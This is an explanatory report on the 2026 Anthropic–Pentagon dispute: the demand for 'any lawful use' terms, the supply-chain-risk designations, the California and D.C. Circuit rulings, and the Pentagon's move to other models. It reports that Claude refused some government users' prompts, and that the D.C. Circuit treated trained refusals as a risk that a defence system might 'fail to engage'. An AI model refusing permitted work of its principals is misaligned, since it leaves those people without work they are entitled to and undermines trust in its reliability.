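Under Secretary Emil Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began examining Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all three million Pentagon military and civilian staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove every usage restriction. It wanted to replace them with a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not the two in dispute.

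*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outraged Michael in early December with his answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. This may have happened at the 4 December meeting that Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic for exceptions came from. The two men nevertheless spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft contract language, and the court described these exchanges as consistently respectful.

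On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every supplier. In the memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

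"Any lawful use" means that the vendor sets no limits beyond the law. A use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general (Defense One, 2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the memorandum, points out that the clause also shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. The Pentagon was taking on that responsibility while loosening its own procedures. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles to speed, and created a board, meeting monthly, that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

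The memorandum made a compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would now breach a department-wide rule. On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits he wanted. He said the limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

By mid-February the dispute was public. An unnamed official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, because the other developers were "just behind" in specialised government applications. Anthropic might have taken this to mean that it had time to bargain.

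Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave this account to the court, and the government did not dispute it.

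Anthropic announced on 26 February that it was turning down what the Pentagon had called its "best and final" offer, according to Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*. President Trump posted his order to every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline.

The drafting continued even then. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close". Anthropic received the designation letter that day. Fortune (2026) reported that Michael soon announced there was no active negotiation. The emails suggest that the remaining gap in the contract language was small, although Michael may have thought a deal was close because he expected Anthropic to give way.

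### The arguments over weapons

Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because its own product is unreliable, which matters more when a model acts with little human supervision. An error that would produce a bad answer in a chatbot could kill civilians or American soldiers in a weapon that chooses its own targets. Amodei did not object to autonomy in principle. In his statement of 26 February, quoted at length in PC Gamer's *We will not knowingly provide a product that puts America’s warfighters*, he called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable.

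The Pentagon can answer that it is used to judging unreliable equipment. It tests each version of Claude, knows the alternatives, and has to weigh the risk of a machine's mistake against the risk of acting too slowly. Michael gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, when a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. In both cases, waiting for a person could lead to more deaths than relying on the machine.

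These examples are persuasive, but Anthropic's prohibition may not cover them. Both involve destroying missiles or drones, whereas the court described a restriction on *lethal* autonomous warfare. A contract could have explicitly permitted such defensive uses. Michael's stronger point is that commanders need to know in advance what they may do. If the boundary is unclear and only the supplier can settle it, the military might have to either ask a company for permission in an emergency or break its contract.

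Michael also said he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for future weapons, as the military gave more autonomy to drones and underwater vehicles. Better models would remove Anthropic's objection, but the company did not offer to let the Pentagon decide when they were good enough. The two sides therefore disagreed about who would certify future models as well as about how reliable current ones were.

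### The arguments over surveillance

Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Even if officials may lawfully look at each of a thousand records about a person, they rarely have time to, which protects most people. A model could read and combine the records of everyone in a city, and every step might still be legal. A contract that permits all lawful uses would not prevent this. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the official using it intended.

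Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If he was right about the law, Anthropic's restriction would not have stopped the Pentagon from doing anything it could lawfully do, and Anthropic would have gained little by insisting on it. The two sides fought over it because they disagreed about who should interpret the limits.

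The Pentagon has a serious case on that question. Elected officials, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the people who decide badly, but not Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own list of forbidden uses, a commander would have to follow dozens of suppliers' rules as well as the law, and a company could change its rules when its leaders or politics changed.

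Anthropic answered that it had never tried to approve or block particular operations. It was declining to sell its product for two purposes, as any supplier may. It also had reason to doubt that "lawful" would be a stable limit. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the department can revise on its own, and in June 2026 Trump ordered a revision within 90 days. Under an "any lawful use" clause, Anthropic would have had no say in that revision and no contractual right to object to its results.

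Michael also argued that relying solely on one model was "one of the mistakes," according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). This would have been true without any dispute, because a supplier can fall behind. It is a good reason to add suppliers but a weaker reason to remove one, since a Pentagon with several models could use another for whatever Anthropic prohibited.

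Anthropic said on 27 February that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The claim has limited value because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and would not have known if an officer had read the terms and dropped a plan. Still, the government had a strong incentive to produce an example in court. It cited the executive's remark and the refused prompts at the public health agency, but neither was a case of the exceptions affecting a mission.

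### How many uses Anthropic prohibited

Anthropic and the California court describe only two prohibitions, but Michael later described a much broader refusal. On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker (2026). He argued that because Pentagon suppliers develop weapons, software they may not use for that purpose is a supply chain risk.

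Anthropic's published usage policy bans both, but that policy applies to ordinary customers. The Pentagon already had looser terms, and Anthropic offered to loosen them further during the talks. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) listed operational planning among the military uses the company was proud to support and repeated that it had only two objections.

The difference matters more for defence contractors than for the Pentagon. A missile maker with an ordinary Claude subscription must follow the ordinary policy, which forbids using Claude to develop missiles. The Pentagon asked for a clause covering contractors and subcontractors but never got one. Michael's description therefore fits the terms that many weapons makers would have faced in November, but not those the Pentagon rejected in February, and it makes the original refusal sound broader than it was.

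### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

Hegseth's six-month limit began on 27 February. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, so the Pentagon was trying to replace one of its intelligence tools during a war. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the change took.

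Many users did not want to switch systems. A March Reuters report in Military Times described staff who delayed in the hope that the two sides would settle. One official said some people had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

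The BBC's sources, however, said that Claude was part of Maven and that the Pentagon had still been using the model a week earlier, including in operations against Iran. Michael had an interest in presenting the change as smooth, while some of the sources were contractors who may have preferred Claude. Both accounts could be partly right if Palantir had moved Maven's main workflows to other models but some users still had access to Claude. The Pentagon announced the end of its use of Claude only after the BBC had asked about it.

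Replacement took 220 days, from 27 February to 5 October. That was over five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed but much less time than Saunders had predicted. Hegseth's January memorandum may have sped this up, since it gave officials a way to waive certification rules. A developer whose model is built into a customer's systems evidently has some protection, but in this case it lasted only months.

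It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon ended up with worse tools. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hindered operations, according to *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026), but he had an interest in saying so because the change affected his company's main military product. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster. In March, however, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok gave inconsistent answers.

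Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But this official attributed the gap to GenAI.mil's restrictions, which kept staff from building agents or connecting a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. These are all selected opinions, and the models changed between March and September.

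### What Anthropic lost

If the Pentagon agreement's $200 million was spread evenly over two years, about $140 million of it remained on 27 February 2026. Anthropic could have lost at most that amount from the agreement itself, and may have lost less because the Pentagon did not have to spend the full $200 million. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* reports that Michael, who had no reason to favor Anthropic, agreed that government work was a small part of its revenue.

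Claude's continued use in the war may not have reduced this loss by much. If the Pentagon accepted Amodei's offer of models at nominal cost, Anthropic supported military operations for seven months and earned very little from them.

The company also lost the chance to expand its government business. It had been discussing a place on GenAI.mil when the Pentagon demanded new terms. A new contract would not restore its lead on classified networks, because the Pentagon now has several suppliers and wants to keep several. There is no public estimate of what these opportunities were worth, but their value could easily exceed the remainder of a $200 million agreement.

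Anthropic could not recover this business by winning in court. When the California court suspended the government's measures in March, it said that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. In September, a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

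### Civilian agencies and allied governments

Civilian agencies had taken no part in the negotiation, but many dropped Claude within days of Trump's order. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs soon did the same. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise Claude, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

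Few of these agencies had any use for autonomous weapons. A housing finance regulator stopped using Claude because the president had told it to, not because the two restrictions interfered with its work. The loss of civilian business therefore depended on the administration's attitude to Anthropic, and the administration could reverse it without either side changing its position on weapons or surveillance.

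The court suspended Trump's order on 26 March, and on 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was making available for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks, according to news reports in the court record, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA were deploying it. By September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was calling the dispute a "kerfuffle" that had passed, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). Michael said he was glad that Anthropic had "fixed their issues with the rest of the government" but that the Pentagon still needed software for all lawful purposes. Around the end of that month Trump met Amodei twice in a week and praised him in front of reporters.

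Agencies' renewed interest in Anthropic did not always bring in revenue. Anthropic told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. This free work may have helped repair the relationship, but it did not replace the revenue from agencies that left.

The effect on allied governments is less clear. The Pentagon's designation governs its own purchases, not those of other countries. But some US allies use Maven to share intelligence with Washington, so a decision about which models run on it could affect them even if they have no objection to Anthropic's terms.

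### Whether "any lawful use" has spread beyond the Pentagon

Hegseth's January memorandum applies only to Pentagon contracts. On 5 June Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to extend a similar policy to the other national security agencies. He told them to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system their missions depend on. He also ordered them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policy. The order also covers subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through a company like Palantir.

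Trump did not name Anthropic or use the phrase "any lawful use" in the memorandum, but Breaking Defense read it as aimed at the company. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), told its clients that the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with developers that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording leaves some room to argue that Anthropic's restrictions are not covered, because Trump referred to a company's *capability* to prevent use and the restrictions gave Anthropic no technical means of doing so. But the agency heads who will apply the memorandum know what prompted it, and may treat the restrictions as covered anyway.

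The policy applies to some civilian departments, because the Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security also run national security systems. It does not set terms for ordinary civilian purchases, such as a model that Veterans Affairs might use to answer letters. Trump asked officials to keep the rules for national security systems consistent with the civilian rules where appropriate. That could make the two sets of rules more similar, but it does not require civilian agencies to demand "any lawful use".

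The memorandum also lets agency heads make exceptions for important work. Breaking Defense reported that this would allow the NSA to keep using Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the department that had excluded Anthropic could keep using the company's most advanced cybersecurity model. Michael had told CNBC in May that Mythos was a separate matter because of its particular ability to find and fix software vulnerabilities. In November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said only that it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things that Anthropic refused to do.

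Anthropic can therefore still sell to national security agencies that think they have no good substitute. But each exception lasts at most a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. A contract that depends on an exception is much less secure for Anthropic than the two-year agreement it had in 2025.

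## How a government can extend the penalty to a developer's other business

The Pentagon could do little financial damage to Anthropic by ending its own contracts, but much more by making Claude a problem for Anthropic's other customers. In late February and early March 2026, the administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, and designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. It also threatened to force Anthropic to sell under a law meant for national emergencies. These measures bind different parties, and they can affect anywhere from almost none to most of Anthropic's revenue.

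### The order to every federal agency

In a post on 27 February, President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that depended on it six months to do so. He wrote that the government would not do business with the company again. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the changeover. He cited no law, set no end date and gave Anthropic no way to contest the decision.

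The order applied to agencies, not to private companies, so it mainly threatened the small share of revenue that came from government. It could also affect some sales through contractors, because an agency that may not use Claude cannot easily accept a product that contains it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a State Department instruction to "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor).

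### The order to military contractors

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further at 5:14 p.m. the same day. He announced that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to the copy of his post that Anthropic (2026) filed in court. This was a secondary boycott, an order for a government's suppliers to stop all business with a company, even business unrelated to the government.

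Most large technology companies sell something to the Pentagon, so the boycott could have affected a large part of Anthropic's revenue. "Any commercial activity" also covers selling *to* Anthropic. Microsoft, for instance, would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic as cloud customers. Losing its cloud suppliers would hurt a developer more than losing many of its customers, because it cannot run its models without computers. Finance chief Krishna Rao's largest estimate, of losses in the billions, was based on this broad reading of the government's orders.

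The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the boycott. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant his words literally, because he had no power to issue such an order. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the government refused to agree to an injunction against it.

An order without legal force can still frighten companies that depend on the person who gave it. As the California court noted, the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the boycott by quietly giving future work to someone else. A contractor that lost a bid this way would struggle to prove why. The law firm Willkie told clients in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that it could not rule out the Pentagon threatening similar designations against companies that kept dealing with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to government.

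### The two supply chain designations

Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), they covered all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services. He used two laws, which give similar powers but define the danger differently.

Congress passed what became Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. It applies only to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. The defense secretary may exclude a supplier from these systems without the usual procedure for banning a contractor, but must first take several steps:

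- consult procurement officials;
- find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
- explain to committees of Congress which alternatives the department considered and why they would not work.

Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) dates from 2018 and is broader. It refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and the last danger it lists is that this person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. According to the appeals court, an agency head who makes the required findings can bar contracts with the supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond beforehand. If the agency head finds an urgent national security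 need, as Hegseth did, the agency can delay both.

Neither law applies to a contractor's business with other customers. At most, the designations could cost Anthropic its direct sales to the Pentagon and whatever contractors spend on Claude for Pentagon projects. The closest measure of that loss is Rao's estimate for Pentagon work alone, which is in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The threat to compel a sale

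Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private companies to supply what is needed for national defence. According to Willkie, the act would in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms.

Unlike the others, this threat would not have taken customers away from Anthropic, and the government might have paid for what it took. But Anthropic would have lost the ability to refuse. Because the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, an order could have overridden them without any change to the model. If Anthropic had trained the limits into the model, the government might have needed to make Anthropic's engineers produce a new version, much as the FBI tried to make Apple's engineers write new software in 2016.

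The government never used the act against Anthropic, so neither court had to decide whether it could. But the threat hurt the government's case. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California lawsuit, noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared the company a danger.

### One contractor under each measure

Suppose a defence contractor spends $1 million a year on Claude. Its engineers spend $700,000 of this on a missile project for which Anthropic has agreed to suitable terms, and its payroll office spends the other $300,000. The contractor does exactly what each measure requires.

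| Measure | Missile project | Payroll office | Annual sales Anthropic loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to federal agencies | Barred if the Pentagon would itself be using Claude in the finished product | Allowed | Up to $700,000 |
| Secondary boycott | Barred | Barred | $1 million |
| Section 3252 | Barred if Claude is part of the weapon, or if the contract depends on it significantly | Allowed | Up to $700,000 |
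| Section 4713 | Barred | Probably allowed | $700,000 |
| Defense Production Act | Allowed | Allowed | Nothing |

In the uncertain cases, coverage depends on how closely Claude is connected to the contract. The regulations for Section 3252 cover equipment that a contractor uses if the contract requires it, or requires it to a significant extent for the work. They exclude equipment the contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". Payroll software is clearly excluded. A coding assistant that engineers find convenient but could do without is harder to classify.

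Under Section 4713, the restrictions apply to work that a company does "as part of the performance of the contract". The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that whether this includes administrative functions depends on the case. An office that uses Claude only to pay salaries is probably not covered, but the restrictions are more likely to apply if it also uses Claude to prepare the labour records on which the company bills the Pentagon.

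The difference between the boycott and the designations is only $300,000 here because the contractor does so much of its work for the Pentagon. For a bank or software company with one small military contract, nearly all the spending on Claude would be for uses like payroll, outside the military contract. The boycott would put all of that spending at risk, while Section 4713 would put almost none of it at risk.

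### The California lawsuit

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington to hear challenges to Section 4713 designations. Anthropic challenged the other measures in the federal district court in northern California.

Judge Lin suspended Trump's order, the boycott and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, 27 days after the two posts. The government appealed a week later but did not ask for an emergency order to restore the measures. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

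On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract terms.

The timing alone cannot settle this disagreement. Amodei's public statement of 26 February was also the company's final refusal, so the punishment that followed the next day could have been for speaking publicly or for refusing. Lin had better evidence in a memorandum of 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited the contract terms, but if they had been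 his only concern, he would have had no need to mention the press.

The government also weakened its own argument, because its fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model would have applied whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If so, the refusal cannot fully explain the punishment.

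Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin ruled that a government-wide ban and a boycott went well beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for employers and customers.

She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by labelling it a security risk and shutting it out of federal work without first letting it respond. Talking to Anthropic earlier could have corrected a serious mistake. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March but dropped it from another a week later, and the government did not dispute that Anthropic had no way to do either.

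Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that nothing less intrusive would work, but he discussed no alternatives in his findings or his letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the intelligence under secretary. Michael completed it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

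Lin cancelled the designation, granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by even seven days. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and on one of the other claims she ruled for five agencies that had taken only interim steps.

### The Washington lawsuit

The appeals court in Washington, by contrast, declined on 8 April to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case, although it agreed to move quickly. Krumins and Ligon report that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The California injunction had already suspended the broader measures, which may be one reason the financial harm looked contained.

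At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). MLex reported that the Pentagon turned down Anthropic's request to reconsider in early June. On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting.

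#### The majority's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided the case largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should imply bad intent because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority instead considered a supplier's effect on a product's function, regardless of motive. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude to decline certain tasks.

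This reasoning applies even though Anthropic cannot access or alter a model after delivery, the fact that most damaged the government's case in California, because Anthropic does all its training beforehand. The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and that a dispute over its use in a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

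A military buyer can reasonably worry that a model will refuse its requests, even if it doesn't think the supplier is a saboteur. But the evidence that this might happen was weak. The refused prompts at the public health agency involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Other developers also train their models to decline some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If such training is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could designate almost any AI developer.

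The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the speech had not caused the exclusion. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post, because the post also complained directly about Anthropic's refusal to allow every lawful use.

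On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond afterwards. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that the matter was urgent because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. That urgency is harder to believe because the government gave itself six months to stop using Claude and kept using it in that war.

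#### The dissent and its supporters

Henderson would have struck down the designation because she thought the law did not authorise it, so she did not consider the First Amendment. She argued that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

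Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives two examples of companies the ruling might reach: a logistics contractor that will not send staff into a war zone without protection, and a cloud provider that says it will cut off service if the government does not pay. The logistics example fits poorly because Section 4713 concerns information technology. The cloud provider is closer to Anthropic's position, since it too could deny the government a working product for an openly stated commercial reason.

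The technology industry objected to the designation on more practical grounds. TechNet (2026), a trade association that filed a brief with three others, argued that the Pentagon had not followed the procedure in Section 4713 and had in effect banned a company from government work without the process such a ban requires. The associations also objected that contractors faced heavy compliance costs because of a dispute that did not involve them. In a brief to the California court, they said that contracts had been cancelled and that members had to re-engineer their products to keep Pentagon work.

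These associations represent companies that sell to the government and could be designated themselves, so they were defending their members as well as Anthropic. The costs are still real, since a contractor cannot always tell whether Claude helped produce a component it bought from someone else.

#### The case for the government

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, it argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must control decisions about war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

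The second point is hard to dismiss. A weapon that stops working because of its maker's principles leaves soldiers as exposed as one an enemy has tampered with. But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, which nobody denied the Pentagon could do. To justify a designation, the government must also show why ordinary purchasing decisions would not be enough.

The Pentagon's best argument was that Claude could return through a subcontractor. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had never raised this concern, and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies banned from government work. But the rule she cited has an exception for off-the-shelf products, which might well include a standard Claude subscription. Section 4713 closes that gap, so the Pentagon had a plausible reason to want this power, even if it did not give that reason at the time.

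#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

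Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here and counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also sees a better chance than usual, citing the dissent and the conflict with California. The request was still pending in late November, and the designation stays in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

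### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions. Lin had no power to review the Section 4713 designation, and the Washington court was not reviewing Trump's order, the boycott or the Section 3252 designation. A company can also fall under Section 4713, which covers any person who manipulates a product, without falling under Section 3252, which covers adversaries who subvert military systems.

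The free speech rulings are harder to reconcile. The courts considered the same negotiation and the same post by Hegseth but disagreed about why he acted. Part of the explanation may be that Lin was judging a boycott and a government-wide ban, which look much more like punishment than an exclusion from Pentagon systems does. The burden of proof also differed. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without Anthropic's public statements, whereas the Washington majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. The Washington decision does not bind the California court, whose rulings are appealed to a different court.

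Lin's ruling in California had little effect within the Pentagon. Section 4713 still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, which is most of what Section 3252 would have allowed. The ruling matters more outside the Pentagon, where it protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to contractors for their nonmilitary business.

Contractors therefore have to treat the Section 4713 order as binding, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises. The contractor in the example should remove Claude from its missile project. It may keep Claude in the payroll office after checking that the office is not performing part of a Pentagon contract. It may also use Claude in work for private customers, and for civilian agencies whose contracts allow it.

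The paperwork may burden companies more than the ban itself. Contracts with the relevant clauses can require a company to find out where it uses Anthropic's products, directly or through suppliers, and to report that use to the government. Larger contractors may ask their own suppliers to certify that they do not use Claude. A supplier should read such a certificate closely before signing. One that covers the whole company would recreate the boycott's effect through a private contract, which an injunction against the government would not prevent.

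### The export controls of June 2026

In June, export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to switch off both models for every customer. The government's stated reason was a security finding, not Anthropic's refusal to accept its contract terms.

The evidence connecting the export controls to the refusal is circumstantial. The administration imposed them about three months after calling Anthropic a security risk, and in the same month that Trump issued his new policy on suppliers who restrict national security agencies. But the White House had been discussing cooperation on Mythos with Anthropic since April, which does not fit a continuing campaign to punish the company. Anthropic did not challenge the controls in either lawsuit, and Lin did not mention them despite looking closely at the government's later conduct for evidence of its motives. On this evidence, losses from the controls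 should not be attributed to the refusal.

The export controls show that the government has a more powerful tool than procurement law. A designation under Section 4713 removes a developer from one department's work, while the controls led Anthropic to cut off paying customers who had no connection with the government. An administration that wanted to punish a refusal could try to use such controls, though it would need a security justification and would probably face a claim of retaliation if its officials had been as outspoken as Hegseth.

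### What remains of the worst case

In February 2026, a developer that refused one customer's terms could, at worst, have lost every customer and supplier that also dealt with the US military. The courts have removed most of that danger for now. Hegseth's boycott had no basis in law, and Lin's ruling bars the government from enforcing it. Agencies may not carry out Trump's blanket order, and the Section 3252 designation no longer has any effect. The government could still appeal all of this.

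The Pentagon may still drop a supplier over its contract terms, refuse it new work and use Section 4713 to keep it out of contractors' military projects. Section 4713 gives other agency heads the same power, so an administration could rebuild part of the government-wide ban one agency at a time. Each would have to make written findings about a security risk, which would be harder for a housing regulator than for the Department of Homeland Security. Lin's injunction would also give Anthropic grounds to object if the real purpose was retaliation. The government could also still use the Defense Production Act, whose limits are untested.

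The courts acted quickly by their own standards, giving Anthropic temporary protection from the broadest measures in 27 days and a final judgment in 181. During those first 27 days, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. By 25 September, 200 days after it sued, Anthropic had obtained no relief from the Section 4713 designation. The Pentagon had by then moved most of its classified work to other models, so even a victory before the full court would come too late to save most of that business.

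## How businesses and consumers responded

Anthropic's customers had to decide what to do about Claude before any court had ruled on the government's measures. In early March, some businesses delayed or cut their contracts, while consumers briefly pushed Claude to the top of Apple's US app ranking. Most of the evidence about businesses comes from Anthropic's own court filings, and most of the evidence about consumers comes from market research firms, which had less at stake but could see only part of Claude's business.

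### What Anthropic's executives told the court

Three Anthropic executives gave sworn declarations supporting the company's request for an emergency court order. Finance chief Krishna Rao gave the broadest forecast, of losses in the billions, and the other two explained in more detail where the losses would come from.

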